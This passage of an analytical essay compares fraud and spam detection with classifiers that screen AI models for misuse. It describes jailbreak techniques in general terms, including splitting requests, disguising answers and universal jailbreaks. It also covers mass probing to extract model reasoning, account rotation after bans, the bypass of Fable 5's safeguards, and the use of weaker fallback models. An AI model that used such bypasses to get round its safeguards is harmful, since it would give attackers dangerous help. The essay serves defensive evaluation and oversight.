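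The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics instead looked at whether the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52 and 94 per cent. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest cut was 23 per cent, and some firms made no cut at all. Firms also told the evaluators that the prospect of paying refunds had prompted them to invest. One said it had invested in new machine-learning models and a way to hold risky payments.

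This pattern is good evidence, but part of it would probably have appeared without the rule. Firms that have an exceptionally bad year tend to do better the next, and firms with poor controls had the most room to improve. The evaluation also can't separate the effect of better detectors from that of warnings, payment delays and extra staff, because the firms introduced them together. It is reasonable to conclude that liability made firms try harder and that this reduced some scams, but not to credit the detectors with the £73 million.

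Some of the fraud probably moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the rule took effect. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase in losses on transfers abroad, the net reduction is about half the measured one.

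It is even harder to tell how much police work has reduced fraud. A bank-funded police unit reported preventing £273 million of fraud in 2025, more than a quarter of the total it has claimed since 2004. Such a figure is an estimate of what criminals would have stolen if the police had not intervened, and it is too high if other criminals took their place.

Random assignment would settle many of these questions. The Instagram experiment with delayed removals could show the effect of a response because chance decided which accounts received it. A bank could show a new warning to a random half of customers making risky payments and compare how many scams each group later reports. This test would still miss fraudsters who moved to another bank.

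### Spam and fake accounts

Spam and fake accounts leave no records comparable to a bank's fraud losses, and most figures come from the companies that run the services. Meta's estimates suggest that the share of fake accounts on Facebook rose slightly in late 2025. The best evidence that a detector reduced abuse still comes from Facebook, where staff checked randomly selected accounts, but those checks covered only one detector for one month.

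For spam, the amount that reaches the inbox matters more than the amount sent. Suppose spammers send somebody 90 messages a day. A filter that catches 99 per cent of them lets about one through each day. If spammers double their output, the filter has to catch 99.5 per cent to keep that number the same. A steady amount of spam in the inbox can therefore mean that filters are improving quickly.

### What honest people pay

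Official fraud statistics leave out the cost of false positives. Stripe's figure for wrongly blocked payments is 0.1 per cent of legitimate ones. As a rough estimate, if the same rate applied to the value of all British card spending, banks and shops would turn away about £1 billion of legitimate purchases a year, compared with £595 million lost to card fraud. But if half the customers paid another way, and shops would have earned 20 per cent on the sales they lost, the cost to shops would be only about £100 million. Even this may be too high, because purchases in shops are probably wrongly blocked less often than those online.

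Lost mail is harder to count, because the sender assumes that the recipient ignored the message and the recipient doesn't know it existed. A filter that misplaces 1 in 1,000 legitimate messages would hide about 11 a year from someone who receives 30 a day. Meta acted on 1.1 billion accounts as fake in the last quarter of 2025. If 1 in 1,000 of those accounts belonged to a real person, the mistakes affected 1.1 million people.

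Frontier Economics estimates that the British refund rule also costs payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, besides the refunds, to prevent fraud, handle claims and report on them. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction in scams leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding £18 million for scams that victims have yet to report and subtracting the £39 million rise in scams abroad changes the result to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Neither range includes honest customers' delays or victims' distress.

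The delays mainly affect customers whose payments firms consider risky, such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Someone who regularly sends money to relatives in another country is therefore likely to face more questions than someone who pays a local plumber. But the evaluation found no clear sign that people were using instant transfers less.

Victims of card fraud also spend time reporting it and waiting for new cards, even when the bank refunds them. Losses on British cards hardly changed between 2016 and 2025, but the number of cards hit by fraud rose from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, so about twice as many cardholders had to report fraud and replace their cards.

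### Has fraud been contained or moved?

Defenders of the present system can argue that constant adaptation keeps losses tolerable. British card fraud costs less than 6 pence per £100 spent, and UK Finance says banks refund almost all victims of card fraud. Losses from unauthorised fraud through online, phone and mobile banking fell from £197 million in 2020 to £104 million in 2025, the lowest since 2014.

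Critics can answer that the losses have moved to people with less protection. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that users in the EEA bore around 85 per cent of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, and more than half of card fraud losses in some countries. A bank's own losses can look tolerable partly because its customers bear the rest.

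Scam rates also tended to be higher at firms that refunded less. Before the refund rule, many British banks followed a voluntary refund code. In 2023 its members refunded 68 per cent of their customers' scam losses, while firms outside the code, excluding one bank with its own guarantee, refunded 17 per cent. Firms outside the code also tended to have the highest scam rates relative to their payments.

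The critics are right about where the losses went, but this shift isn't inevitable. Scam losses that British victims never got back fell from £326 million in 2021 to £222 million in 2025. Nearly all of that drop came from refunds, since total scam losses were almost the same in both years. As banks point out, the fraudster still keeps the money, but refunds make firms that could prevent the next scam pay when they don't.

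The protection remains uneven. Victims got back 88 per cent of the money lost in scams covered by the rule between October 2024 and March 2026 (PSR, 2026). When Frontier Economics also counted most other domestic scams, the share was 65 per cent. It ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, partly because they record scams differently. The PSR plans to consult formally on its scam policies in December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

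## What does this record suggest for other learned systems with adaptive opponents?

The record of fraud and spam detection suggests that any learned system needs regular retesting and quick repair if its opponents can see the results and try again. It doesn't suggest that quick repair is always enough. The closest current case is the misuse classifier, a detector that screens requests to an AI model, and usually the model's answers, for help with crimes or weapons. Its opponents use jailbreaks, which are requests worded or arranged to get past a model's safeguards.

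### The argument by precedent

The argument runs as follows:

1. Opponents adapted to fraud, spam and abuse detectors.
2. The accuracy these detectors had at launch did not last.
3. Operators coped by measuring misses, repairing weaknesses and retraining quickly.
4. Some other learned systems have opponents of the same kind.
5. Those systems therefore need the same measuring, repairing and retraining.

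Opponents adapted to the older detectors, sometimes within hours, and they are adapting to misuse classifiers too. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a rival AI developer probed Claude the way spammers probed filters. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the rival used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

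Banned opponents also came back. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models, and quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic also reports that employees of another developer, Zhipu, gave up on its Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a probably Russian influence operation returned. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and is describing its competitors' conduct, so these cases show that opponents adapt but not how many do.

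It is harder to show that a misuse classifier gets worse after launch. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Further testing found that the system handled two kinds of attack badly, those that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and those that disguise the answer. Both would presumably have worked on launch day, so the original score was incomplete rather than out of date. More testing before launch can make a score more complete, but it cannot show what attacks opponents will invent later.

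The third premise is too strong, because card chips, login checks and refund rules also helped to limit fraud. The record therefore supports retraining as one part of a defence, but it contains no example of retraining alone keeping determined opponents out.

### How quickly a misuse classifier can be repaired

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could repair a classifier after seeing very few attacks. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained a classifier on the imitations and on harmless requests. Averaged over three AI models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6 per cent for the same kinds of jailbreak and by 93.6 per cent for variants the classifier had not seen. Refusals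 of harmless requests rose only slightly.

After retraining without the imitations, about 12 per cent of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3 per cent when the researchers used the full number. A language model can write a realistic request, but a payment company can't easily use imitations because an invented payment may not resemble anything a thief would send.

However, Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak soon after the model answered, so their test had almost no label delay. They also fixed the variants in advance, and they warn that attackers who knew the method might find ways to exploit it. The models they defended date from 2024 or earlier.

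The repair of a newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5, shows what the work can involve. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company suspended the model, trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless programming requests more often.

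The 99 per cent figure covers one known technique, so it is comparable with the 99.6 per cent in the laboratory test but is weak evidence about variants. The suspension lasted until the government lifted its export controls, so its length doesn't measure how long the retraining took. Anthropic found that several older models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that this miss did little harm.

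### Where the cases differ

The argument's conclusion follows only if the new system resembles the old ones in the ways that made retraining useful. Misuse of AI models varies so much that it needs two columns:

| | Small card payments | Scams and mass copying of a model's answers | Help with a weapon that could kill thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| How misses become known | Cardholders dispute them | Investigators find patterns across accounts | Red teams or investigators find them, or an attack reveals them |
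| How soon | Days to months | Days to months | Possibly years, or never |
| Harm from one miss | The price of the goods | Usually small | Possibly catastrophic |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Mostly, by a refund | Partly | No |
| What the opponent wants | Repeated profit | Repeated profit or a large volume of answers | One success |

Cardholders have a reason to check their statements for fraud, but no one receives a comparable record of what an AI model told someone else. Misuse may also be hard to recognize from a single conversation. Anthropic describes a network of dating apps on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and it was only possible to see that the apps were deceiving their users by looking at the whole operation.

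Some business customers also arrange for Anthropic not to keep their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a public test of a tool for these customers. The tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

A reviewer may be unable to label a case even after reading everything. A cardholder knows whether she made a payment, but research on how to weaken a virus can also show what makes it dangerous. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify the user's intent in such highly technical work, so it can't allow all the beneficial uses while blocking all the harmful ones. A correct label may never exist for these cases, so waiting longer for one doesn't help.

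A bank can stop a thief from using a stolen card again by cancelling it, but an AI developer that bans an account doesn't get back what the model has already produced. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but by then the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

The middle column is much closer to spam and payment fraud. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in the copying campaign it attributes to Alibaba. No single answer matters much in such a campaign, so a safeguard that blocks most requests is useful. Operators can also learn from the requests it misses in time to interrupt the rest of the campaign.

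### What a 1 per cent miss rate means

Suppose fraudsters attempt 10,000 payments a month, each worth €50, and the detector misses 1 per cent of them. The 100 missed payments are worth €5,000. If a new disguise raises the miss rate to 10 per cent and the repair takes half a month, the extra loss is €22,500. A large payment company can refund the victims, study the missed payments and keep operating.

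Now suppose a misuse classifier faces 100 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon, and misses each with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the classifier could miss no more than about 1 attempt in 10,000. Someone who gets an answer may still be unable to build a weapon. But if only 1 in 1,000 of the people who got through could cause a disaster costing €10 billion, the average loss would be €10 million a year, whereas the payment detector loses €60,000 a year at its normal miss rate. Nobody knows the true figures for weapons, and in most years the loss would be zero, so an operator who had only been lucky could easily conclude that the system was safe.

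Learning from misses also prevents much less harm in the second case. The payment company can prevent most of the remaining loss if it repairs its detector after the first ten of those 100 missed payments, but if the first successful weapon causes the disaster, the repair comes too late.

Two classifiers with the same miss rate can offer very different protection. Suppose a weapons project needs detailed answers to eight questions. If the classifier misses 1 request in 100 at random, an attacker needs about 800 attempts to get all eight answers, and investigators have hundreds of blocked requests to notice. But if 1 attacker in 100 has a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a field, that attacker may get all eight answers on the first try. Researchers therefore search for universal jailbreaks separately instead of relying on the average miss rate.

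Disguising an attack does have a drawback for the attacker, as in Dalvi's spam game. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two jailbreaks on a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one and 49 per cent with the other. The large difference suggests that attackers could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

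### Does the analogy mislead?

Fraud teams learn to tolerate some misses, because each one helps to train the next detector. This habit would arguably be dangerous where a single miss could kill many people. Peng and colleagues write that their own method, rapid response, may be inadequate alone if one harmful answer can directly cause substantial damage, and that it works better when each failure does little harm. Anthropic goes further for advanced biology, arguing that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer such abilities.

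The analogy can also make the defender's position look worse than it is. Developers can write down what a model must not help with, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes generating training examples from such rules. A developer can therefore train against a new threat before anyone has carried it out, whereas training on labelled fraud can't begin until the first cases have occurred. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the AI model's internal activity while it writes an answer. Ordinary users can't see that activity, so the probe is somewhat like the hidden second model that Sethi and Kantardzic proposed, though unlike that model, it helps decide what the system blocks.

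Better training data may slow opponents down, but systems still need retesting because an old test result may not hold for a new attack. Retesting matters more where one miss could be disastrous, because the operator has to find the weakness before an opponent does. In those cases, the record from fraud, spam and abuse detection doesn't justify relying on real losses to reveal weaknesses.

The fraud record also offers better approaches than retraining for such cases. Chips in payment cards nearly ended counterfeiting without requiring anyone to guess who was a thief. Limiting access to a system's dangerous abilities to verified laboratories likewise relies less on guessing a stranger's intent, though it excludes some honest researchers and someone may steal a trusted user's account.

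### An expiry date for the launch score

People who supervise a learned system, such as a company's board or a regulator, usually receive a test score when it launches. Tests by Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, show the limits of such a score. The researchers asked red-teamers to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The figures for the final system come from Anthropic's summary of the work.

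| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Quick check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final system, with internal probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

The final system also flagged only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, so it may well be the best of the four. But the vulnerability counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally weak and the attempts were comparable, chance alone would give the last one a result this good about 15 per cent of the time.

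The score also depends on who attacks the system. Nobody in the paid testing programme found a jailbreak that made the third system in the table answer all eight questions in full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A supervisor should therefore ask about the testers' skill, tools and hours as well as the result.

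Opponents can also make far more attempts than testers. At its peak, the copying campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day. At that rate, it would have matched the testers' 198,000 attempts on the final system in about 95 minutes. Those requests had a different purpose, and an attacker may learn less from a thousand similar attempts than from one clever one. Even so, a test of that size can't represent all the attempts a system could face in a year of use.

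A launch score should therefore expire after a set period, such as three months, unless new tests confirm it. It should expire earlier if somebody finds a serious bypass, the developer changes the model, or many new users gain access. A set period alone would not have helped with Fable 5, since the government acted on the bypass three days after release.

### An owner for the search for misses

Someone must be responsible for looking for misses, and they need access to the data and the authority to demand a fix. Otherwise a low number of known misses may only mean that nobody looked. In one such search, Anthropic staff examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking and says it updated its classifiers as a result.

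A supervisor can test how well investigators find misuse by planting cases. Suppose a red team sets up 50 accounts that misuse the system, and the investigators find 20 of them, or 40 per cent. If they also find 30 real cases in the same period, there were probably about 75. This estimate is too low if real opponents hide better than the red team, but it gives the investigators a reason to find more cases, whereas a target of few known misses would reward them for finding none.

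The investigators also need contacts at other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so each developer may see only a harmless-looking part. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, when Claude refused requests, the operator of a platform for researchers sent them to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

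Supervisors should ask about false positives too. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700, or about 3 per cent. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher or lower, because many people never appeal and the company judges the appeals itself.

### A fallback while the repair is made

An operator needs a fallback for the time between discovering a serious weakness and repairing it. A payment company can send doubtful payments to human reviewers or lower its limits for a week. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Honest users usually still get some answer, and attackers get less help.

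Opponents will move to the fallback, however, so it must be safe too. Anthropic found that a researcher had spent weeks using two of its weakest models to plan work on a dangerous flu virus, because the classifiers on its stronger models blocked such requests. Anthropic judged that the two models had given limited, mostly clerical help, but this will be less reassuring as the weakest models available improve.

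A fallback should also be narrow enough to use. The June order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. Before launch, a supervisor can ask which abilities, regions or user groups the operator could switch off separately, and have staff practise doing it. A developer can't switch off copies of a model that the public has already downloaded.

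The severity of the response should depend on the weakness. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Fable 5 bypass would score low on the first because older models could do the same work. On this scale, the bypass might have justified a new classifier without a suspension, though a government may reasonably be unwilling to rely on the developer's own score.

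A hurried repair should also have its own expiry date, by which the operator must replace it or show that it is still needed.

Delaying a model is least disruptive before anyone depends on it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.
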